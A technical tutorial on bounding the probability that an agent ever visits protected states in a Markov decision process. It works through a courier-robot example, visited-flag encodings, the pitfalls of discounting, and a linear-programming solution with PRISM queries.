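# Bounding the probability that an agent visits protected states in a Markov decision process

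## Markov decision processes and the probability of ever visiting a state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts one step at a time and collects reward. Each action has several possible outcomes, and the model gives a probability for each. Operations researchers use MDPs for planning, and computer scientists use them to verify protocols and controllers. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, MDPs are the standard way to describe the program's environment.

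A designer usually cares about more than reward, and may want the agent to keep out of certain states, such as a collision or a room full of confidential files. These are the protected states, which the literature also calls unsafe, bad, avoid or failure states, depending on the field. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that absolute safety is often unattainable. A robot's wheels may slip, for example, and sometimes every available course of action carries some risk. Instead of banning protected states outright, the designer can choose a threshold λ and ask for the most rewarding behaviour whose probability of ever entering a protected state is at most λ.

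### States, actions and policies

Suppose a courier robot stands at a junction in a building with a parcel to deliver to an office. A records room, which the robot should not enter, lies off the same corridor. The robot can take a shortcut past the records room or a detour. If it takes the shortcut, it reaches the office with probability 0.5 and misjudges the turn and enters the records room with probability 0.5. If it takes the detour, it reaches the office with probability 0.3, enters the records room with probability 0.1, and finds the way blocked and returns to the junction with probability 0.6. Once the robot enters either room, it stays there. The probabilities come from a small example in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) of a task with a safe procedure and a risky one.

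A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states S with a starting state s₀, a finite set of actions A(s) for each state s, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, the number of times the robot has returned to the junction doesn't affect where the detour leads. If it did, perhaps because the battery was draining, the modeller would have to include the battery level in the state.

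A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, and so on. By convention, a docked robot keeps "staying" forever, so its run is also infinite.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent randomised policy, uses the whole history so far to assign a probability to each available action. A policy is deterministic if it always assigns probability 1 to a single action, and stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the time or the earlier history. A policy can have either property, both or neither. For example, a robot that tosses the same weighted coin every time it stands at the junction follows a policy that is stationary but randomised. If it tosses the coin only on its first visit and takes the detour on every later one, its policy is not stationary, because its rule for the junction changes after the first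 visit. Policies are also called strategies, schedulers or adversaries, and stationary policies are also called memoryless.

Expected total reward is the average, over runs, of the sum of the rewards. Expected discounted reward first multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards therefore count for less, and the sum stays finite even if the agent receives rewards forever. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) uses costs instead of rewards and treats the total as the special case γ = 1.

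Discounting can change which route is better. Suppose a delivery is worth 1, so that each attempt at the detour earns 0.3 on average and the shortcut earns 0.5. A robot that always takes the detour returns to the junction and tries again whenever it finds the way blocked, which happens with probability 0.6. Without discounting, its expected total reward is 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for always taking the shortcut. With γ = 1/2, each return to the junction halves the value of a later delivery, so the detour's value falls to 0.3 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.43, while the shortcut's stays at 0.5. The two routes are equally good at γ = 2/3. A designer who values fast deliveries therefore has a reason to prefer the shortcut, even though it more often ends in the records room.

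### The probability of a visit

Write B for the set of protected states. The visit probability of B from a state s, under a policy π, is the probability that a run starting in s contains a state of B at least once:

Pr_π( sₜ ∈ B for some t ≥ 0 ).

This definition has no deadline or discounting, so an entry at step 1,000 counts as much as an entry at step 1. Ten entries also count the same as one. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) expresses the visit probability as the probability that the first hitting time is finite. The first hitting time is the first step at which the process is in B, or infinity if the process never reaches B.

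For the robot that always takes the detour one can simply add up the ways of going wrong. It enters the records room on the first try with probability 0.1, on the second with probability 0.6 × 0.1, on the third with 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, and the series sums to 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. In a model with thousands of states and loops within loops nobody would want to list the paths, and it is easier to write one equation per state. Under a stationary policy π, with π(a | s) the probability of action a in state s, the visit probabilities v(s) satisfy

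v(s) = 1 if s is in B,

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) otherwise.

The second line holds because, when the agent is outside B, its probability of ever visiting B is the average of the probabilities from the possible next states, weighted by how likely the agent is to move to each. For the always-detour robot, the junction's equation is v = 0.6v + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, and its solution is again 0.25.

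That calculation set the office's visit probability to 0, which the equations alone do not justify. A docked robot stays where it is, so the office's equation is v(office) = v(office), which every number satisfies. If v(office) = c, the junction's equation gives v(junction) = 0.25 + 0.75c, and the whole system of equations holds for any c between 0 and 1. With c = 1/2, the junction would have a visit probability of 0.625. With c = 1, every state in the building would be certain to lead to the records room, including the office, which the robot never leaves. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the same observation about any state with a loop on itself. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that setting every value to 1 solves the equations for any model.

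The correct solution is the least one, meaning the one with the lowest value in every state. If we start with 1 on B and 0 everywhere else and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equations, the value at a state after n rounds is exactly the probability of a visit within n steps. For the always-detour robot at the junction, the sequence is 0, 0.1, 0.16, 0.196, 0.2176 and rises towards 0.25. Any other solution with values between 0 and 1 is at least as high as the starting values in every state. Averaging preserves that order, so the solution is still at least as high after every round, and therefore at least as high as the limit, which is the probability of ever visiting B.

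In practice, the modeller makes the solution unique by searching the model's graph for the states from which the policy can never reach B and setting their values to 0 before solving the equations. In this example, the office is such a state, so c is 0 and the junction's value must be 0.25.

### The lowest visit probability any policy can achieve

So far the policy was given. A designer who is about to choose λ needs to know first how low the visit probability can go, and for that it is enough to replace the policy's average over actions with a minimum:

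m(s) = 1 if s is in B,

m(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′) otherwise.

Again the least solution is the right one, and m(s) is the minimum visit probability from s.

The courier's building has three states, few enough to do by hand. The records room has m = 1. The office has m = 0, since the robot can only stay there. At the junction the detour contributes 0.6m + 0.1 and the shortcut contributes 0.5, so

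m = min{ 0.6m + 0.1, 0.5 }.

The shortcut cannot attain the minimum, because m would then be 0.5 and the detour would give a lower value, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. The detour therefore attains it, so m = 0.6m + 0.1, and the minimum visit probability at the junction is m = 0.25, which is below the shortcut's 0.5. This agrees with Forejt and colleagues, who calculate that the greatest achievable probability of finishing the task is 0.75, since 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

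As before, a graph search can find the states with value 0 in advance. It starts with the set B and repeatedly adds any state in which every action has some chance of leading into the set collected so far, until no more states can be added. The junction is added in the first round because both of its actions can lead to the records room, while the office is never added. The states left out are exactly those from which some policy is certain to avoid B. The search depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities.

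For larger models, software usually approaches the probability from below by repeating the update, as in the sequence above. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that stopping early yields only a lower bound. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, and some algorithms also bound the error from above.

There is always a stationary deterministic policy that minimises visits, so a table with one action per state is enough. When the problem also includes reward, such a table may not be enough.

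### The bounded problem

With these definitions the designer's request fits in one formula. From the starting state s₀,

maximise E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over all policies π with Pr_π( sₜ ∈ B for some t ≥ 0 ) ≤ λ.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this the reachability-constrained optimization problem when the discount factor γ is below 1. Setting γ = 1 gives the total-reward version, where the total is finite. Some papers state a safety level δ, the required probability of never entering B, so λ = 1 − δ.

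The problem has a solution only if m(s₀) ≤ λ. A designer who demands λ = 0.2 at the courier's junction is asking for something no policy can deliver, however little reward it collects. At the other end, no policy there has a visit probability above 0.5, so any λ of 0.5 or more rules nothing out. Four policies show what lies between:

| Policy at the junction | Kind | Visit probability | Total reward | Discounted reward (γ = 1/2) |
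|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always detour | stationary, deterministic | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Always shortcut | stationary, deterministic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut with probability 0.4, every time | stationary, randomised | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Shortcut with probability 0.4 the first time, then always detour | non-stationary, randomised | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

If the aim is total reward, safety and reward do not conflict in this building, because the detour is safer and also delivers more often. They do conflict under discounting, because the shortcut earns the most but exceeds the limit when λ = 0.4. The robot that tosses its coin every time also exceeds the limit, while the robot that tosses only once stays within it.

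The formula ranges over all policies, including history-dependent ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow these because the formula discounts reward but not visits, so an optimal stationary policy may not exist.

Verification tools have a compact notation for such questions. PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a description of an MDP and computes probabilities and expected rewards from it. Its modelling language describes each action by a condition and a list of outcomes with their probabilities; Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a university lecture, writes the moves of a grid robot this way. With 0 for the junction, 1 for the office and 2 for the records room, the courier's two actions become:

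```
[detour]   s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.3:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
[shortcut] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=2);
```

After the modeller labels state 2 "records", the query `Pmin=? [ F "records" ]` returns the minimum probability of ever visiting that state, where F means "eventually". From the junction, this minimum is 0.25. Replacing `Pmin` with `Pmax` gives the maximum, 0.5.

It would be natural to guess that `P<=0.3 [ F "records" ]` expresses the bound in the designer's problem. It does not. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, a page of the tool's manual, a bound of this kind on an MDP is true only if every policy meets it, and here the shortcut makes it false. The designer wants to know whether some policy meets the bound, and which of those earns the most. For that PRISM has a separate form, which PRISM's *Multi-objective properties* describes:

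```
multi(R{"delivery"}max=? [ C ], P<=0.3 [ F "records" ])
```

The first part of the query maximizes the expected total of a reward named "delivery", and the second allows only policies with a visit probability of at most 0.3. For the courier, the answer is 0.75, which the robot earns by always taking the detour. The C sums reward without discounting, so the query expresses the γ = 1 version of the problem.

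## Writing the bound into the planning problem

Standard planning methods compare actions by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of what follows. The bound on visits does not have this form, because it depends on whether the robot enters the records room at any point in a run, and the robot's current position may not be enough to determine whether it already has.

Control engineers meet the same difficulty when they bound the chance of leaving a safe region before a deadline. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) represent whether a run stayed safe as a product with one factor per step, equal to 1 if the state at that step is safe and 0 if it is not, so a single unsafe state makes the whole product 0. Dynamic programming, the usual solution method, works backwards from the last step and assigns one value to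 each state at each time. This fails with the product in the objective, because a state's value also depends on whether the run has been safe so far.

The modeller can make the current state show whether a visit has happened, either by ending the run at the protected state or by adding a visited flag to the state and letting the run continue. In both cases, the agent's first entry counts as 1 and every other step counts as 0. The sum over a run is 1 if the agent visits the protected state and 0 otherwise, so the expected sum is the visit probability.

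### Ending the run on entry

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, take the simpler route. They treat protected states, which they call error states, as terminal, and add one absorbing state to which the process moves afterwards. The move from an error state to the added state costs 1, and every other move costs 0. No run can make that move twice, so

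Pr_π( sₜ ∈ B for some t ≥ 0 ) = E_π[ Σₜ cₜ ],

where cₜ is the charge at step t. Placing the charge on the way out of the error state, not on the way in, makes the formula correct even for a run that starts in one. The sum has no discount factor, or equivalently a discount factor of exactly 1.

When the courier robot always takes the detour, each attempt has probability 0.1 of ending in the records room, so it adds 0.1 to the expected charge. The robot makes 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 attempts on average, so the expected charges sum to 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, which equals the visit probability found earlier.

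The charge is counted separately from the reward. In Geibel and Wysotzki's example, the reward is the yield of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure rises too far. They think an explosion that could kill people should not be measured in the same units as yield. A large negative reward for exploding would also steer the agent away, but the designer would not know how likely an explosion still was.

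Protected states are often not terminal in the original model, so the modeller has to change the transitions. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) keeps the transitions from admissible states and makes every other state lead only to itself. Otherwise the process could leave the admissible region and return, and its later state would not show that it had left.

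This construction suits events that end the task, such as a plant explosion or a drone crash, but not a courier robot that can leave the records room and still deliver its parcel. The visit probability would still be correct, because nothing after the first entry can change whether the robot entered. But the planner would leave out all the reward the robot could earn afterwards, and the resulting policy would not specify what the robot should do next.

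### Adding a visited flag

For missions that continue after reaching B, Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, add a flag to every state x. The state is (x, 0) if the process has not yet reached B and (x, 1) if it has. A move into B sets the flag to 1, and every other move leaves it unchanged. A run that starts in B starts with its flag at 1. The probabilities of the underlying moves stay the same.

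Suppose the courier can now leave the records room and return to the junction, which takes one step and earns nothing. In the PRISM notation, with f for the flag, the moves become:

```
[detour]   s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.3:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2)&(f'=1);
[shortcut] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=2)&(f'=1);
[leave]    s=2 -> (s'=0);
```

The flag starts at 0 and no command resets it. The charge of 1 falls on the move that changes it.

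Because the flag is part of the state, the agent can act differently after a visit, which can increase its return. In the discounted problem with γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.25, the robot must always take the detour until its first visit, because any use of the shortcut would push the visit probability above 0.25. After a visit, the bound no longer restricts the robot, and the shortcut is the better route from the junction, with a value of 0.57 against 0.44 for the detour. A robot that switches to the shortcut after a visit earns 0.449 from the start of the mission, compared with 0.444 for one that always takes the detour. Both have a visit probability of exactly 0.25.

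In Ávila and Junca's example, the difference comes from where the run starts. The agent begins in one of five states with equal probability and wants to reach a goal. Two of the states are protected, so runs that start there already count as visits. They contribute 0.4 to the visit probability, which is limited to 0.5. At one unprotected state, the agent can choose between two actions. The risky action passes through a protected state, from which the agent can be sure of reaching the goal. The other avoids protected states but sometimes leads to a dead end. An agent that starts at this unprotected state may choose the risky action with probability at most 0.5. An agent that arrives there from a protected starting state can choose it every time without raising the visit probability. A stationary policy on the original five states must use the same action probabilities in both cases, so it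 reaches the goal less often.

A policy that uses the flag is stationary on the doubled state space but history-dependent on the original one. Omidi and colleagues remark that whether a policy is stationary depends on the modeller's choice of state space.

### Deadlines and abandoned missions

Control engineers usually plan over a fixed number of steps N, and call a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set at any point in those steps a joint chance constraint. Schmid and colleagues encode it in their 2023 paper with a binary variable b, which is the visited flag with 0 and 1 swapped. It starts at 1 if the first state is safe and 0 otherwise, and at each later step it is multiplied by 1 if the new state is safe and by 0 if not. At step N, b equals the product of these 1s and 0s over the whole run, so its expected value is the probability of a safe run.

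The encoding is exact, but it can produce strange policies. If every safe action has a high cost, the lowest-cost way to meet the bound may be to fail deliberately in some runs. For example, a quadcopter might crash on purpose because it uses no battery afterward. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single choice between two actions. The first costs nothing and is certain to be unsafe, while the second costs 1 and is safe with probability 0.5. If the required probability of safety is 0.25, the unique optimum is to choose between them with a fair coin. Compared with always taking the second action, this halves the expected cost and lowers the probability of safety from 0.5 to exactly the required 0.25.

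Whether this is a fault depends on the application. A building that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer can be cooled again, and trading some discomfort for lower bills is reasonable. An airline has no use for the fuel it saves on flights that crash. For the second kind of case the 2026 paper minimises the cost of safe runs only, and this takes one more state variable. The construction has three parts:

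- A single absorbing state stands for the whole unsafe set, so the final state reveals whether the run was safe. If the process can leave the unsafe set, a binary variable does the same job.
- A running total c records the cost so far. It starts at 0 and grows at each step by that step's cost.
- After the last step the controller makes an extra choice u, either 0 or 1. It pays u times the total cost, and receives a safety credit of u if the run was safe and 0 otherwise.

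The constraint is that the expected credit must be at least 1 − λ. After an unsafe run, the controller gains nothing by choosing u = 1, so it chooses 0 and the cost of the run is not counted. Both the cost and the credit now depend only on the final state and the final choice, so dynamic programming applies again. In the one-step example, always taking the costly action also becomes optimal, since failing on purpose no longer reduces the cost.

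Schmid and colleagues compared the two objectives on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. Under the usual objective, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery and otherwise took a long, safe route. Under the new objective, its successful deliveries had a lower average cost, 19.7 against 21.8 over 1,000 simulated runs. The failed runs may cost more, because the new objective ignores their cost. Tracking the running total of cost also makes the model much larger, since the planner must treat the same position reached at different costs as separate states. When the cost is continuous, the planner must round it to a grid, which introduces further error.

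### Encodings that bound something else

It is easy to write a sum that looks like the visit probability but isn't. The table gives four quantities for three invented behaviours. If the designer wants a visit probability of at most 0.05, only the behaviour in the first row should pass.

| Behaviour | Visit probability | Expected steps spent in B | Discounted charge on first entry (γ = 0.99) | Highest probability of being in B at any one step |
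|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters at step 1 with probability 0.02, then stays five steps on average | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Certain to enter at step 300, for one step | 1 | 1 | 0.049 | 1 |
| Certain to enter for one step, at a random time from step 1 to step 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If we count every step the agent spends in B, the expected count is the visit probability multiplied by the average number of steps in B among the runs that visit. Each of those runs spends at least one step there, so the expected count is never below the visit probability, and a policy that keeps the expected count under λ is safe. But this requirement can be far too strict, as the first row shows. If the protected state is absorbing and every step there is counted, a single entry makes the count infinite. In the original courier's building, no policy would then satisfy any finite bound, because even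 the safest one enters with probability 0.25.

Control theory obtains the same sum from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the events "in B at step t", it bounds the visit probability by the expected number of steps in B. Schmid and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that such approximations are known to be conservative, especially over long horizons. How conservative they are depends on whether the steps in B are clustered. Suppose the agent is in B with probability 0.0005 at each of 100 steps, independently. The sum is 0.05 and the true visit probability is 0.0488, which is close enough for most purposes. If the same 0.05 comes from an agent that rarely enters B but then stays for fifty steps, the visit probability is only 0.001.

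Discounting can make the constraint too loose. If an entry into a protected state at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1, a late entry adds almost nothing to the total, so a policy can pass the test with a visit probability far above λ.

Discounting gives the equations a single solution, which removes the need to search for the least one, but the discounted equations describe a different quantity from the probability of a visit. The docked robot's equation becomes v(office) = γ v(office), whose only solution is 0. Repeated updates converge to the solution of the discounted equations from any starting values. With γ = 1/2, however, a courier that always takes the shortcut has a discounted charge of 0.25, although it enters the records room half the time. A limit of 0.25 on the discounted charge would therefore rule out nothing.

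An agent can also lower its discounted charge by waiting. At γ = 0.99, pausing for 69 steps before a dangerous move roughly halves the charge but doesn't change the probability of visiting a protected state. If the agent's reward does not depend on time, such pauses lower the charge without reducing the reward, so the planning problem favors them.

A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the error. In *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that the discounted figure tends to the true probability as γ tends to 1, under a condition that ordinary "never reach B" requirements meet. The paper's algorithm therefore solves a sequence of problems. Another fix works when every run ends by some step N. Each entry then adds at least γᴺ to the discounted figure, so the visit probability is at most that figure divided by γᴺ. With γ = 0.99 and N = 300, guaranteeing a visit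 probability of at most 0.05 would require a discounted bound of about 0.00245. That would rule out a policy whose only risk is an entry at step 1 with probability 0.003.

Omidi and colleagues measured a related error on a simulated pendulum that a motor must keep upright in gusts. They computed the set of starting positions and speeds from which some policy is certain to keep the pendulum within its limits, and compared it with the set from an earlier discounted method. The discounted set was slightly too large with discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98 per step, and the excess was larger at about 0.97. From each of the extra starting points, every policy had some probability of eventually breaking the limits.

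El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, consider vehicles that search a disaster area and should not be in certain regions too often. They impose the constraint B xₜ ≤ d separately at each time t, where xₜ lists the probabilities of being in each state at time t, d lists upper limits, and B is a matrix, not the protected set. If B is the identity matrix, the constraint limits the probability of occupying each state at each time.

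This kind of limit makes sense for a swarm. If 200 vehicles follow the same policy, a limit of 0.05 on a region means that on average at most ten of them are there at once. It does not limit how many pass through during the mission. In the third row of the table, all of them do, because each vehicle enters at its own time. In general, the probability that a vehicle ever visits the region lies between the largest of its probabilities of being there at each instant and the sum of those probabilities.

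Schmid and colleagues give a reason why engineers often settle for the weaker requirement when there is no deadline. Under mild assumptions about the noise, a system that runs forever will eventually leave its safe set with probability 1, so it cannot achieve any λ below 1, though it can still meet a bound per instant.

### The long-run fraction of time

If the process can never leave B, the probability of being in B at step t equals the probability of having entered B by step t. This probability never decreases as t grows, and its limit is the probability of ever visiting B.

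Ávila and Junca use this to express the visit probability as an average over time. Give the agent 1 for every step it spends in B and divide the total by the number of steps. If B is closed, meaning that the process stays in it after entering, then

lim (1/N) Σ Pr_π( sₜ ∈ B ) = Pr_π( sₜ ∈ B for some t ≥ 0 ),

where the sum runs over the first N steps and N goes to infinity. The proof needs one fact from calculus, that the running averages of a convergent sequence have the same limit as the sequence itself. Omidi and colleagues prove the identity for every policy, including history-dependent ones, when the goal and the protected set are both absorbing.

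A run that enters B stays there forever, so the fraction of its time spent in B tends to 1. For a run that never enters, the fraction is 0. Averaging this fraction over runs therefore gives the share of runs that enter B. Entering at step 3 or at step 300 gives the same result, because a finite delay doesn't change the long-run fraction. Discounting failed because it made the result depend on when the run entered.

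The average can converge slowly. For the original courier that always takes the detour, the visit probability is 0.25, but the average is 0.188 over the first 10 steps, 0.244 over 100, and 0.2494 over 1,000. A short simulation that used the fraction of time to measure risk would therefore underestimate it, and counting the runs that enter a protected state would be better.

The identity fails for a set that the agent can leave. A courier that walks through the records room once and then docks at the office forever has a visit probability of 1, but the long-run fraction of time it spends in the records room is 0. Ávila and Junca therefore apply the average to the flagged model. Once the flag is 1 it stays at 1, so the states flagged 1 form a closed set under every policy, and the long-run fraction of time spent in them equals the visit probability.

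This encoding is most convenient when the objective is also the probability of reaching a state. A reward of 1 per step in an absorbing goal state then makes the objective a long-run average too, and a single linear program can handle both. The encoding works less well when reward is discounted, since only the objective then gives less weight to later steps.

### Several protected sets

A building may have a records room, a server room and a laboratory. If the designer cares only whether the robot enters any of them, the three rooms form one protected set, and a single flag is enough. A bound of 0.05 on this set limits the probability that the robot enters at least one of the rooms. It still allows the robot to enter the laboratory with probability as high as 0.05.

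If some rooms matter more than others, the designer can set a separate threshold for each. Teichteil-Königsbuch's framework allows any number of such bounds in one problem. Teichteil-Königsbuch gives the example of a nuclear plant where one requirement is that a certain reactor should fail with probability below 10⁻⁹ while two others are working. Separate bounds also limit the probability of entering at least one of the rooms, again by Boole's inequality. With thresholds of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, that probability is at most 0.05. Bounding it directly at 0.05 would guarantee only 0.05 for each room, so a single bound can't replace the stricter separate thresholds.

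If entering any protected state ends the run, the model can bound the probability of visiting each room separately without recording past visits. It counts entries to each room, and each run has at most one entry. If the mission continues after an entry, the state must record which rooms the agent has already entered, because only the first visit to each room counts toward that room's bound. With one visited flag per room, k rooms give 2ᵏ combinations of flags, so a building with 1,000 positions and ten protected rooms could need 1,024,000 states.

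This growth affects finding a policy much more than checking one. Checking a stationary policy on the original states requires solving one set of equations for each room's visit probability, so ten rooms take ten calculations of the original size. Finding a policy requires tracking the combinations of flags because the best action may depend on all of them together.

Sometimes fewer combinations are enough. Combinations that no run can reach need no states. For example, if one room lies behind another, no run can visit the back room without also visiting the front one. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses a single variable for two sets, a safe region and a target. The variable is 0 once the run has failed, 1 while it is safe and still under way, and 2 once it has reached the target. Two separate flags would have four combinations, but three values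 are enough because nothing more needs to be tracked after a run has succeeded or failed.

### What the marking leaves out

The flag has two values, so a robot that enters the records room for a second counts the same as one that spends an hour inside. Visits after the first don't count toward the bound. Ávila and Junca simulated 500 runs of an object drifting across a grid of obstacles, and found that after hitting one obstacle the object no longer avoided the others. Similarly, the courier that switches to the shortcut after its first visit to the records room makes one more visit on average, compared with a third of a visit if it had kept to the detour.

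If second visits also matter, a designer can give the flag a third value and bound the probability of reaching it. If the harm grows with every step, as with a dose of radiation, the expected number of steps in B is the right quantity to bound. The designer can also give different weights to harms of different sizes, but the sum is then an expected harm rather than a probability. A 0.001 chance of a harm of 50 would count the same as a 0.05 chance of a harm of 1.

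The designer can also mark only what the model contains. If the state is just the robot's position, the planner can keep the robot out of the records room but cannot distinguish a robot that photographs the files through the open door from one that rolls past. To bound the probability of a photograph, the designer would have to add "has taken a photograph" to the state and mark the states where it is true. Harm that the state does not represent, or that occurs in an unmarked state, does not count toward the bound, however likely it is.

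## Solving the bounded problem as a linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to conditions that each require a weighted sum of the unknowns to equal a constant or stay on one side of it. The difficulty in writing the bounded problem this way is choosing the unknowns. Once the problem is in this form, standard solvers can find the optimum, so the designer needs no special algorithm.

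A courier robot works in a new building. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal, enters the records room or chooses to stop. The threshold is λ = 0.05.

| Place | Action | What happens | Expected reward per use | Probability of entering the records room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | long | goal with probability 0.99, for a reward of 6; records room with probability 0.01 | 5.94 | 0.01 |
| Start | short | leads to the corridor | 0 | 0 |
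| Start | stop | ends the run | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | push on | goal with probability 0.9, for a reward of 10; records room with probability 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Corridor | back | returns to the start at a cost of 1 | −1 | 0 |

### Why the unknowns are counts

The obvious unknowns are the policy's own action probabilities. Suppose the robot takes "short" with probability p at the start and "long" otherwise, and turns back in the corridor with probability q. It then returns to the start with probability pq, so it stands there 1 / (1 − pq) times on average, and its visit probability is

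( 0.01(1 − p) + 0.1 p(1 − q) ) / (1 − pq).

The unknowns multiply each other and also appear in the denominator, so a bound on this expression is not a linear condition. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), there is no known linear program for MDPs with the policy as the unknown, although the policy would be the most natural choice.

Expected visit counts avoid the problem. Let y(s, a) be the average number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s. Each use of "long" carries a 0.01 chance of entering the records room and each use of "push on" a 0.1 chance. A run can enter only once, so the visit probability is

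0.01 y(long) + 0.1 y(push on),

however often the robot goes back and forth in between. The expected reward is 5.94 y(long) + 9 y(push on) − y(back), which is also a weighted sum.

Counts can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities. If the robot always takes "short" and turns back half the time, it uses "short" twice on average, "back" once and "push on" once. Its reward is 9 − 1 = 8. Its visit probability is 0.1, the same as if it never turned back, because it always pushes on eventually.

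### The flow equations

An arbitrary list of non-negative numbers need not be the counts of any policy. For example, the robot cannot push on three times per run if it enters the corridor only once. The counts have to balance. The agent must leave each state as often as it arrives there, where starting in a state counts as one arrival. For the courier this gives two equations:

y(long) + y(short) + y(stop) − y(back) = 1 at the start,

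y(push on) + y(back) − y(short) = 0 in the corridor.

The goal and the records room need no equation, since the robot never leaves them.

For a general MDP, write α(s) for the probability that a run starts in s, and P(B | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads straight into the protected set B. If runs start outside B and end on entering it, the program is:

maximise Σ r(s, a) y(s, a)

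subject to

Σₐ y(s, a) − Σ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′) = α(s) for every state s where the run continues,

Σ P(B | s, a) y(s, a) ≤ λ,

y(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The subtracted sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′) that can lead to s. The single constraint with λ on its right-hand side expresses the whole safety requirement. It limits the flow into the protected states, just as the flow equations track the flow into every other state.

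If the mission continues after a visit, the modeller uses the model with a visited flag, and the safety row includes only the moves that set the flag.

The reward in the program must be undiscounted, because a single count per action cannot be used to compute both a discounted sum of rewards and an undiscounted sum of visits.

### The courier's solution

With five unknowns, we can solve the courier's program by hand. The corridor equation gives y(short) = y(push on) + y(back). Substituting this into the equation for the start gives

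y(long) + y(stop) + y(push on) = 1,

because each run ends after exactly one of these three actions. Going back costs 1 and gains nothing, so the best value of y(back) is 0. What remains is to maximise 5.94 y(long) + 9 y(push on) subject to

y(long) + y(push on) ≤ 1,

0.01 y(long) + 0.1 y(push on) ≤ 0.05.

If the robot always pushes on, it breaks the second condition. If it always goes long, it earns 5.94 and uses only a fifth of the allowed risk. The best solution meets both conditions with equality, at y(long) = 5/9 and y(push on) = 4/9. The visit probability is then 0.05 and the expected reward is

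5/9 × 5.94 + 4/9 × 9 = 3.30 + 4.00 = 7.30.

To confirm that no other counts do better, we can rewrite the reward as

5.6 ( y(long) + y(push on) ) + 34 ( 0.01 y(long) + 0.1 y(push on) ) − y(back).

The first bracket is at most 1 and the second at most 0.05, so the reward is at most 5.6 + 34 × 0.05 = 7.30.

The numbers 5.6 and 34 solve the dual program, a linear program with one unknown for each row of the original. Without the safety row, the dual's unknowns are the values of the states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes this value program, which minimises the starting state's value while requiring each state's value to be at least what any of its actions gives. The safety row adds one more unknown, here 34, which acts as a penalty on visits.

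To turn the counts into a policy, divide each count by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = y(s, a) / Σₐ′ y(s, a′).

At the start the total is 5/9 + 4/9 = 1, so the robot takes "long" with probability 5/9 and "short" with probability 4/9. In the corridor the total is 4/9, all of it from "push on", so the robot always pushes on. If a state's total is 0, the formula does not apply, and the policy can use any action there because it never reaches that state.

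### Why the counts and the policies match

The method relies on two facts. The normalised policy must really have the visit probability that the program assigned to it, and no history-dependent policy may do better than the program's optimum. Both follow from a theorem that Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) prove in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. They consider an MDP with several target sets, all absorbing, and a required probability for each. Under a mild condition on the model, which comes up again below, these statements are equivalent:

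- Some stationary policy, possibly randomised, reaches every target set with at least its required probability.
- The flow equations have a non-negative solution in which the flow into every target set is at least its required probability.
- Some policy of any kind reaches every target set with at least its required probability.

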